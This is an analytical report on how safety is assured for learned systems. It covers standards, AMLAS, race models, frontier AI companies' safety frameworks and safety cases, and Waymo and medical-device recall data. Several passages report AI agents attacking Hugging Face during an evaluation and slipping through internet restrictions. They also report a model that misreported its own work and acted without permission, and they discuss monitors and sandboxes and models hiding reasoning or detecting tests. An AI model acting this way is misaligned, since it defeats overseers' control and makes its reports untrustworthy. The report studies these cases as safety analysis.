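UL, an American safety organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020 for products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars. The standard requires a company to write a safety case and have it independently assessed. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the safety case must address, and it requires the company to track indicators in service that would reveal a false assumption. For example, if the case assumes that the car seldom loses sight of a pedestrian, the company measures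 how often this happens on the road. UL 4600 sets no pass mark and prescribes no engineering method. This helps explain how it could be published only a year after SAE and EUROCAE founded their committee, because people who disagree about how to verify a neural network can still agree that a company should explain its method.

### AMLAS applied to a pedestrian detector

Developers using these documents must work out for themselves how to argue convincingly that a learned component is safe. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for this, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of the safety case, and a developer who finds a problem at one stage returns to an earlier one. The following example, with made-up numbers, applies AMLAS to a detector in a car that brakes automatically for people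 on a crossing.

1. Scoping. The developer describes the car, its operational domain and what the detector contributes to safety. Suppose the car travels at up to 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and the system requirement is to notice anyone on the crossing from 50 metres away. With half a second's delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 7 + 14 = 21 metres to stop. That leaves 29 metres, or about two seconds, in which to detect the person.
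2. Safety requirements for the component. The developer translates the system requirement into terms that engineers can test. A camera taking ten images a second takes about 20 in two seconds, so one requirement might be that the detector finds the person in at least five of these in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters. A requirement for robustness would extend this to rain, dusk and people in wheelchairs. The developer also has to validate the requirements by showing that a car whose detector met them would in fact stop in time.
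3. Data. The developer specifies what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Images from roof-mounted cameras might not be relevant if the product's camera sits behind the windscreen. The data falls into three sets, for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification, and the developers must not see the verification set.
4. Model learning. The team chooses a type of network, trains it and tests it on the second set. It records the reasons for its choices, for instance why it accepted more false alarms in return for fewer missed pedestrians.
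5. Verification. People with enough independence from the developers test the finished model on the third set. To support the limit of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, they need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. They may also use mathematical proof where it applies, and they examine any failures for a pattern.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the car and test the two together. They check whether the car's own computer is fast enough and what happens when the lens is dirty. They also add ways to notice when the assumptions from the earlier stages no longer hold.

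AMLAS makes gaps in an argument easier to find. If the verification data contains no wheelchair users, a reviewer can see that stage 3 has not supported a requirement from stage 2. But AMLAS leaves the developer and the assessor to decide how much evidence is enough, so two teams could follow all six stages and hold their detectors to very different levels of safety.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues carried out all six stages for a pedestrian emergency brake and published the complete safety case. Their work shows that a team can complete the method, but not that the resulting car would be safe on a road, because the system ran only in a simulator.

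The first stage also limits where the method can be used, because it requires a known system with known hazards and safety requirements. The developer of a general-purpose model does not have these. A company that builds such a model into a particular product could begin at stage 1 but would have trouble at stage 3, because it usually did not choose the training data and may not be allowed to see it.

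### AI progress over the same years

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives one measure of how much AI changed while the committees worked. On METR's revised set of tasks, it rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It therefore grew roughly 200-fold in 35 months, doubling about every four and a half months. METR's confidence interval for the newer model is wide, but this makes little difference to the trend, because the two ends of the interval give doubling times of 3.5 and 5.5 months.

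Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index. The top-scoring model changed repeatedly during the same period.

| Date | Event in standard-setting | Model leading Epoch's index | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards for the AI Act | GPT-4 | 126 |
| December 2024 | Aviation committee publishes its taxonomy | o1 | 142 |
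| August 2025 | ED-324 draft goes to public consultation | GPT-5 | 150 |
| October 2026 | First AI Act standard takes legal effect | GPT-6 Astra | 167 |

However, both measures describe general-purpose models, which most of these standards do not address. ED-324 covers networks that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, and these were already common when the committee first met. Some of their safety properties have improved slowly, as the plateau on RobustBench shows.

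### How much of the delay speed explains

The aviation committee excluded most of the new technology instead of repeatedly rewriting its draft to keep up, and it still needed more than seven years. This suggests that rapid progress is not the main reason for the delay. Aviation standards also take a long time when the technology is familiar, and the time ED-324 has taken is unremarkable compared with DO-178C, the revised standard for conventional aircraft software. The committee responsible for DO-178C began work in 2005 and finished in December 2011, more than six years later, although it had an established standard to start from.

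The 1,800 comments on the first ballot suggest that consensus was hard to reach, although some may have been about wording, so the number alone doesn't show how deep the disagreements were. The committees also seem to be short of people. The Commission pays for secretarial support and for outside experts to fill possible gaps in technical expertise on the European standards. The speed of AI development may contribute to the shortage indirectly, since a booming industry competes for the same machine learning specialists, but money and staff could ease it without slowing AI down.

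Gaps in scientific understanding explain more of what the documents contain. ED-324 stops at level C, TR 5469 has a class for technology that nobody knows how to assure, and UL 4600 and AMLAS leave it to judgement whether the evidence is sufficient. A larger committee could finish such documents sooner, but it could not include a verification method that researchers have not yet found.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the adoption of AI in safety-critical areas lags decades behind invention. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, which depends on how quickly people and organisations change. In earlier work with colleagues, they examined about 50 systems that predict individuals' futures to make decisions about them, for instance in criminal justice, and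 found that nearly all used decades-old statistical techniques.

They think there are good reasons for this slowness, and give the example of a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic. It did well in the company's validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected. Such mistakes are harder to find in complex models, which gives cautious organisations a reason to prefer simple ones.

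If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, standards committees have more time than the table suggests, because what matters is how fast learned components reach aircraft, hospitals and factories. But adoption is slow partly because standards are missing. An aircraft maker that has no accepted way to certify a learned component will not install one, however good it is. Slow adoption therefore does not prove that the lack of standards is harmless, since that lack may be keeping out safe components as well as dangerous ones. The Epic case is another reason not to rely too much on slow adoption, because hospitals adopted the tool before outsiders had found its faults.

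The argument holds only where an authority can refuse to approve a product. Aviation has such an authority, but an engineer at a chemical plant can ask a general-purpose model for advice about a valve without anybody certifying the model for that purpose. In cases like this, the speed of AI progress explains the lack of standards much better. If a committee had started writing a standard for GPT-4 in May 2023 and taken as long as the European quality management standard took, it would have finished in October 2026, when the leading model could do tasks hundreds of times longer than GPT-4 could. The European standards now in preparation concentrate on high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which does not give companies the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

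## Safety frameworks of frontier AI companies, and the effect of competition

There is no standard for general-purpose models, so the companies that build them mostly follow rules they wrote themselves. They publish these rules as safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does if it finds them. These companies also compete for customers, and one that spends longer on testing may lose sales to a faster rival.

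### Two companies and a release date

Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and each can test its model for one month or three. The market is worth $100 million in profit. If they release at the same time, each earns $50 million. Otherwise, the first to release earns $70 million and the second earns $30 million. Accidents will later cost a company $25 million on average after a short test and $10 million after a long one. The table shows each company's profit after accident costs, in millions of dollars.

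| | B tests for one month | B tests for three months |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for one month | A 25, B 25 | A 45, B 20 |
| A tests for three months | A 20, B 45 | A 40, B 40 |

Whatever B does, A is $5 million better off testing for one month, because it gains $20 million in sales and loses $15 million through accidents. The same is true for B, so both test for one month and end up with $25 million each, although both would prefer to test for three months and have $40 million each.

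*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, calls this a collective action problem. They point out that such problems can be good for the public. In a price war, for instance, companies earn less than if they had all kept prices high, but customers pay less. Cutting back on safety is different because it may hurt other people, including some who never bought the product. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as drivers.

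The result in the table depends on how much of the harm the companies pay for. If a change in liability law raised their accident costs by 40%, a short test would cost $35 million in accidents and a long one $14 million. The $21 million difference would exceed the $20 million gained in sales, so each company would choose the long test whatever the other did. Askell and colleagues explain the pharmaceutical industry this way. Drug companies also profit from releasing products early, but liability, regulation and the risk to their reputation make unsafe drugs expensive for them.

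Askell and colleagues expected these incentives to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. The developer may not know either, and regulators may set rules that are too strict or too lax. A company also cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so it may give the largest risks too little weight. Market pressure thus comes partly from a lack of scientific understanding. If engineers could measure how safe a model was, customers and courts could reward the safer company.

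The argument also assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, since a later company can learn from the first one's research and mistakes. To analyse a pessimistic case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme situation, in which the first AI is so powerful that only the winner's precautions matter. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad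 as a disaster.

Consider first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. However, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team has no reason to change its safety once the gain equals the loss:

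s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1.5 and enmity e = 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.75, which means a 25% chance of disaster. Five teams settle at 0.3, which raises the chance to 70%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 removes the risk with two teams and lowers it to 40% with five.

The race can also become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For the two teams with e = 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 25% to about 52%. The stronger team always wins, but when its rival is close behind, it has to cut its safety to stay ahead. Its safety level equals its lead in capability divided by e, again up to 1, so only a team with a large lead can be careful and still win.

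These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has a single race and no customers, courts or regulators. Askell and colleagues think AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. They would then deal with the same customers and regulators repeatedly, which would give them more reason to protect their reputations.

### From a capability threshold to a safeguard

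In a safety framework, a company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, tests whether a model has reached the threshold, and adds safeguards if it has. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently" minimised the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

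On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet the higher threshold, Critical, for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then began to monitor all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for any work involving the model. Many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in its statement *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later, so a Critical rating adds conditions but does not rule out a release.

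Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is built on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that the companies' policies share, such as conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and the intention not to underestimate a model's capabilities in tests. METR adds that each policy reflects a distinct approach to risk. The companies thus agree on many of the subjects a framework should cover, a first step towards agreed methods, but they agree much less on what to do about each one.

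Some of these rules now have a legal counterpart. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, for some risks, to models it uses internally. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and OpenAI says it includes practices that go beyond the law. In the two-company example, a legal duty has an advantage over a voluntary one because it also binds the rival.

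### Comparison with the eight traditional steps

Autopilot engineers first describe the system's environment and requirements and then search for hazards, whereas a safety framework begins with a list of dangerous capabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby reviewed company and national frameworks from the perspective of the traditional engineering process and thought hazard analysis, system boundaries and the level of tolerable risk all needed much more attention.

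On hazards, they object that the commitments companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024 focus too narrowly on catastrophes that malicious users might cause with future models. A model can also do harm through its own faults, and a small risk can become intolerable when millions of people are exposed to it. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day and gives dangerous medical advice in one in a million of them. It would give dangerous advice 100 times a day, even though it may not have reached any capability threshold.

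OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had not covered these failures. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It considers this an argument for releasing models gradually. Gradual release is reasonable if early use can do little harm, but traditional engineers are expected to search for hazards before anyone uses the system.

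Bloomfield and Rushby warn against analysing only the algorithm, because the system also includes its users, the organisation that runs it, and the infrastructure that delivers updates. The places where a developer trains and tests a model are part of the system too, and an incident in July 2026 supports this broader view. During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until then, OpenAI had not monitored all the training and other runs in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on those it considered most dangerous.

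How much risk is tolerable is partly a political question. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Britain, where a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the regulator to publish how it decides which risks people should have to accept. They also report a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers, so a developer cannot simply copy the limit for an older technology. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders decide when a risk is "sufficiently" small. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour is also based on judgement, but outsiders can compare it with the evidence.

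One criticism that Bloomfield and Rushby made in early 2025 has since lost some force. They found that frameworks did not mention runtime monitors or defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that one can fail safely). Companies relied on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes layers that include sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can reach), monitoring and alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how the model will behave, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring.

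As with N-version programs, the layers help less if they tend to fail in the same situations. OpenAI uses AI models to test its sandboxes, and its monitors are also learned, so a weakness these models share could affect several layers at once.

### The move towards safety cases

A safety framework contains the beginnings of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the argument implicit in existing frameworks, which is that a model cannot cause a catastrophe because tests show it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. For a more capable model, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe.

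Astra's Critical rating meant OpenAI could no longer use the first argument about cyberattacks. That argument can also fail earlier, when testers can't establish what a model can do, as happened when METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. The other arguments are harder to support because they concern how a model and its safeguards will behave in situations testers may not have thought of.

OpenAI adopted the idea of safety cases for training in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it is difficult to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges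 at each level of capability.

Under the guidelines, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. A training run should not continue if this happens too often. Developers should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its reasoning from monitors. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

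*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes reviewers who can each veto a training run, including the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, the run should stop automatically. These internal controls are useful, but all the named reviewers work for the company, which gains if training continues. In aviation, a regulator outside the company can also reject the safety case.

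A safety case for training may nevertheless be easier to write than one for a released model. A safety case applies to a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A general-purpose model has no single context after release, but during training the developer chooses the computers, network connections and tasks, and can therefore describe the environment and look for hazards much as an aircraft engineer would. OpenAI now thinks frontier training should be done without live internet access, which would simplify that environment further.

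Even a good safety case can quickly go out of date after release. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often build products on a model that another company maintains and can update outside their control. If a hospital's software supplier has argued that its product is safe with one version of a model, that argument may not hold for the next. The supplier may not be able to freeze the model the way an aircraft maker can usually freeze the configuration that the regulator approved. Lee and colleagues therefore want safety cases to be updated continually with results from tests and monitoring.

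By 18 November, seven weeks after describing safety cases as an aspiration, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced them. It also wrote that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from internal use to release. OpenAI moved far faster than the aviation committee, which has worked on its guidance for more than seven years, but it did not need the agreement of competing manufacturers and regulators, as the committee does.

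### Signs of competitive pressure

Documents like these are good evidence of a company's stated rules, when it changed them and the reasons it gave, but poor evidence of what happened inside the company, such as how carefully staff ran a test or whether a deadline cut it short. Readers learned about the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, for example, because OpenAI disclosed them after the Hugging Face incident.

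In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards (reported that month in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Armstrong and colleagues derived a similar result for teams that know each other's capabilities, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead.

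A serious argument for the new rule is that if a careful company pauses and its rivals do not, customers move to the less careful companies, and the pause may make nobody safer. Askell and colleagues likewise think companies are more likely to cooperate when they have little to lose if others do not. But every company can use the argument for the rule, and if they all do, none of them pauses. The rule change is the most direct evidence of market pressure, because the condition for pausing refers to competitors as well as to the danger of the model.

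OpenAI also says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026 put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it must make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws partly on TechCrunch. OpenAI was arguing for common standards when it said this, so it had a reason to emphasize the disadvantage.

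OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A job that needs 100 units of computing therefore takes 120 with monitoring. A rival that left out this safeguard could do the same work with about 17% less computing power (20/120), or do more work with the same amount.

The pace of releases is weaker evidence. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the release cycle had become too fast. A month leaves little time to study how people use one model before the next appears. But the short interval does not show that OpenAI skipped or shortened any test, and in this case its internal tests found serious problems.

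### Pauses and a cancelled release

Competition does not always outweigh safety. Several times between July and September 2026, OpenAI stopped work that its rivals were continuing. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each job before letting it resume. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was also on hold, until 28 August according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

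In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of those models. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

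Anthropic also slowed some of its work. In August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models, the first stage of their training, by six weeks. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said this decision did not depend on any safety incident.

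These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the market explanation, but OpenAI's main pauses followed incidents or a new finding about how dangerous a model was. The pauses fit the two-company example with higher accident costs, because a public incident makes it more expensive to carry on as before. They do not show that either company would have tested for longer if nothing had gone wrong.

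OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that cancelling the release was in the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports its own work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to cancel. Its loss was also limited, because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market and the company hoped to use the cancelled model's base for later versions.

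thezvi suggested that Anthropic could now afford to hold back its next large models, because its Opus 5.5 was ahead of OpenAI's best. That is the same logic as in Anthropic's February policy and in the race model, where a lead pays for caution. It would be more telling if a company that was behind, and had suffered no recent incident, delayed a product that its customers wanted. Anthropic's six-week delay meets part of this description if its statement is accurate, but thezvi's account suggests that Anthropic was ahead in late September.

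By 23 October, OpenAI had resumed some of this work or was preparing to. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* ends with a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences. In November, OpenAI said its new requirements were slowing its releases. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company has also called for international standards, partly because they would help solve collective action problems.

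Common rules could give companies more time to test their models, but would not provide the methods for testing them. OpenAI doubts that its safety cases can match those for aircraft and reactors, and its reason is technical rather than commercial. In the two-company example, a law could require both companies to test for three months. If the tests could not show whether a model was safe, the law would delay both releases by two months, and the companies would know little more about the danger.

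## What crash records, recalls and accident investigations show

Once a system is in use, people can count the harm it does instead of predicting it from tests. For systems with learned components, some of the most detailed public records of harm come from driverless taxis. Medical devices have a longer history of recalls, and investigators have explained what went wrong in a few accidents.

### Waymo's crash record

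By the end of June 2026, Alphabet's taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Difference |
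|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row compares about 3 crashes with an expected 58. Chance matters with so few events, but the 95% interval around a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo also had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 that the baseline predicts. It did least well in rear-end collisions. It had 88 that injured people, compared with an expected 169, and these made up almost half of its injury crashes.

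An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), covered Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. It found 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 55% fewer crashes reported to police. The reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed since then, although the distance driven has grown almost fortyfold.

### How Waymo built the human baseline

Waymo took its figures for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because dense parts of a city have more crashes. It counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because two human drivers who collide add two cars to the human count, while a driverless fleet usually has only one car in a collision.

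Waymo raised the human rate of injury crashes to 3.77 per million miles because a federal estimate suggests that people do not report 32% of these crashes to the police. The police records alone would give 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be lower than that, but by 74% instead of 82%. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

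The baseline also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. It is suitable for judging whether Waymo's taxis make the roads safer, but less suited to judging whether they drive as well as a sober, attentive person. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, accounted for the age of the cars by comparing insurance claims over about 25 million Waymo miles with those of people driving recent models. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

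### Objections to the comparison

Waymo designed and carried out the main comparison itself. Its methods are published in peer-reviewed journals, the crashes come from reports that federal law requires, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. This makes the comparison much more credible than an unsupported company claim, but anyone who repeats it starts from Waymo's choices. The analysis leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle. Police data leave out such vehicles too, so the comparison is consistent, but if a Waymo taxi stopped abruptly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the crash would not count. Waymo also classes a crash as "unknown" in the serious-injury category if it cannot get the police report in time. That category has only about three crashes, so a few unknown cases could change the percentage noticeably.

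Deaths are too rare to compare separately, as Waymo acknowledges. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. That distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure applies only to a fleet that has killed nobody. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, which is sensible with so little data, but a system could prevent most serious injuries and still have a rare fault that kills several people at once.

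The record also applies only to certain places. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the taxis drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. None of the five areas has much snow. The human baseline excludes freeways, so the 82% and 95% reductions do not apply to freeway driving.

### How Waymo decides that a release is safe

Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough before each release, and does not claim that its crash record proves they are. Under a procedure it calls its Safety Framework, engineers evaluate each new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving and the running of the service. In its safety case, Waymo argues that there is an "absence of unreasonable risk".

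One of the tests compares the system's ability to avoid collisions with that of an imaginary driver who is always unimpaired and watching the danger, a stricter standard than the average human driver. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo then checks its pre-release judgements against the crash record.

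Waymo is the strongest evidence that a company can build working practice for learned components before its industry has agreed on standards. It has a defined operational domain, a hazard analysis, criteria, a safety case and feedback from the road. It could draw on UL 4600 but had to choose its own pass criteria. Waymo has also taken its time since Google started the project in 2009, and rapid progress in AI over that period did not prevent careful engineering of a single product.

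Waymo's published figures are weakest as evidence about individual software releases, because they combine all versions. A worse version could therefore go unnoticed for a while. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in its four older areas by the end of 2025. Six months later, the total for those areas was 262.7 million, so the taxis were covering about 3.5 million miles a week. To show with 95% confidence that a release causes no more serious-injury crashes than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 3 / 0.21 ≈ 14 million miles without such a crash. That takes about four weeks if every car runs the new release. Showing the same for deaths would take about a year and a half, longer than a company is likely to leave its software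 unchanged.

### Recalls of Waymo's cars

Crash counts don't include hazards that have not yet caused harm. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo knew of no collisions, so none of these events appears in the comparison with human drivers.

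*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes Waymo's explanation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for road vehicles, that it had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could therefore register as being in the way and drive on. This was a failure of requirements validation, because two sensible requirements conflicted and the car followed the wrong one. Waymo said the sensors for avoiding pedestrians worked throughout, but even perfect pedestrian detection would not have made the cars obey school bus laws.

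Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles the next month. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if a later change fixed what the November update had not.

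More recalls followed in 2026, most of them concerning unusual road conditions. In May, NHTSA published a recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) explains that Waymo owns all of them and restricted their use in bad weather on the day of the first incident. Few carmakers could correct a fault that quickly, because their customers own the cars.

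The next recall, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts at least 13 incidents and reports that Waymo had already restricted freeway driving while it worked on a solution. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. It then issued two more recalls, one because its cars could keep driving in closed freeway lanes and one because they could misunderstand police officers directing traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, but a collision revealed the problem with manual traffic control.

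The objection about restricted areas matters most on freeways. Waymo's good record comes from surface streets, and when the company expanded its operational domain, its cars met a hazard that its release procedure had not adequately addressed. As with the delivery fleet that moved to a snowier city, a long safe record in the old domain gave no protection in the new one.

Federal investigators are also looking at a January 2026 accident in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. This may well be true, but the comparison comes from Waymo itself.

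### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Records on medical devices cover many manufacturers. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI-enabled devices through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The procedure does not require prospective testing on people, in which the maker chooses the patients first and then observes how well the device works.

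*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3%, had 182 recalls between them. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. The most common cause was wrong diagnoses or measurements, with 109 recalls. The early timing suggests that many of these faults were already present when the FDA cleared the devices, and that better testing might have found them.

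The researchers then used a statistical model to separate several possible influences on recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). This is consistent with validation finding faults before release. But careful companies may be more likely both to validate a device and to design it well, so the figure does not show how many recalls a validation requirement would prevent.

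A second study found a weaker connection. Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. The paper still concludes that missing information was associated with a higher chance of recall.

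Simple counts make the difference look larger. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), which appears to cover the same 903 devices, companies had reported clinical studies for about half of all the devices but only 13 of the 43 that were recalled. The recall rate was therefore roughly 3% for devices with a reported study and 7% for those without. Ren and colleagues' model adjusts for other characteristics and shrinks weak effects towards zero, which may explain its lower estimate. Together, the studies make it likely that devices without validation are recalled more often, but how much more often is uncertain.

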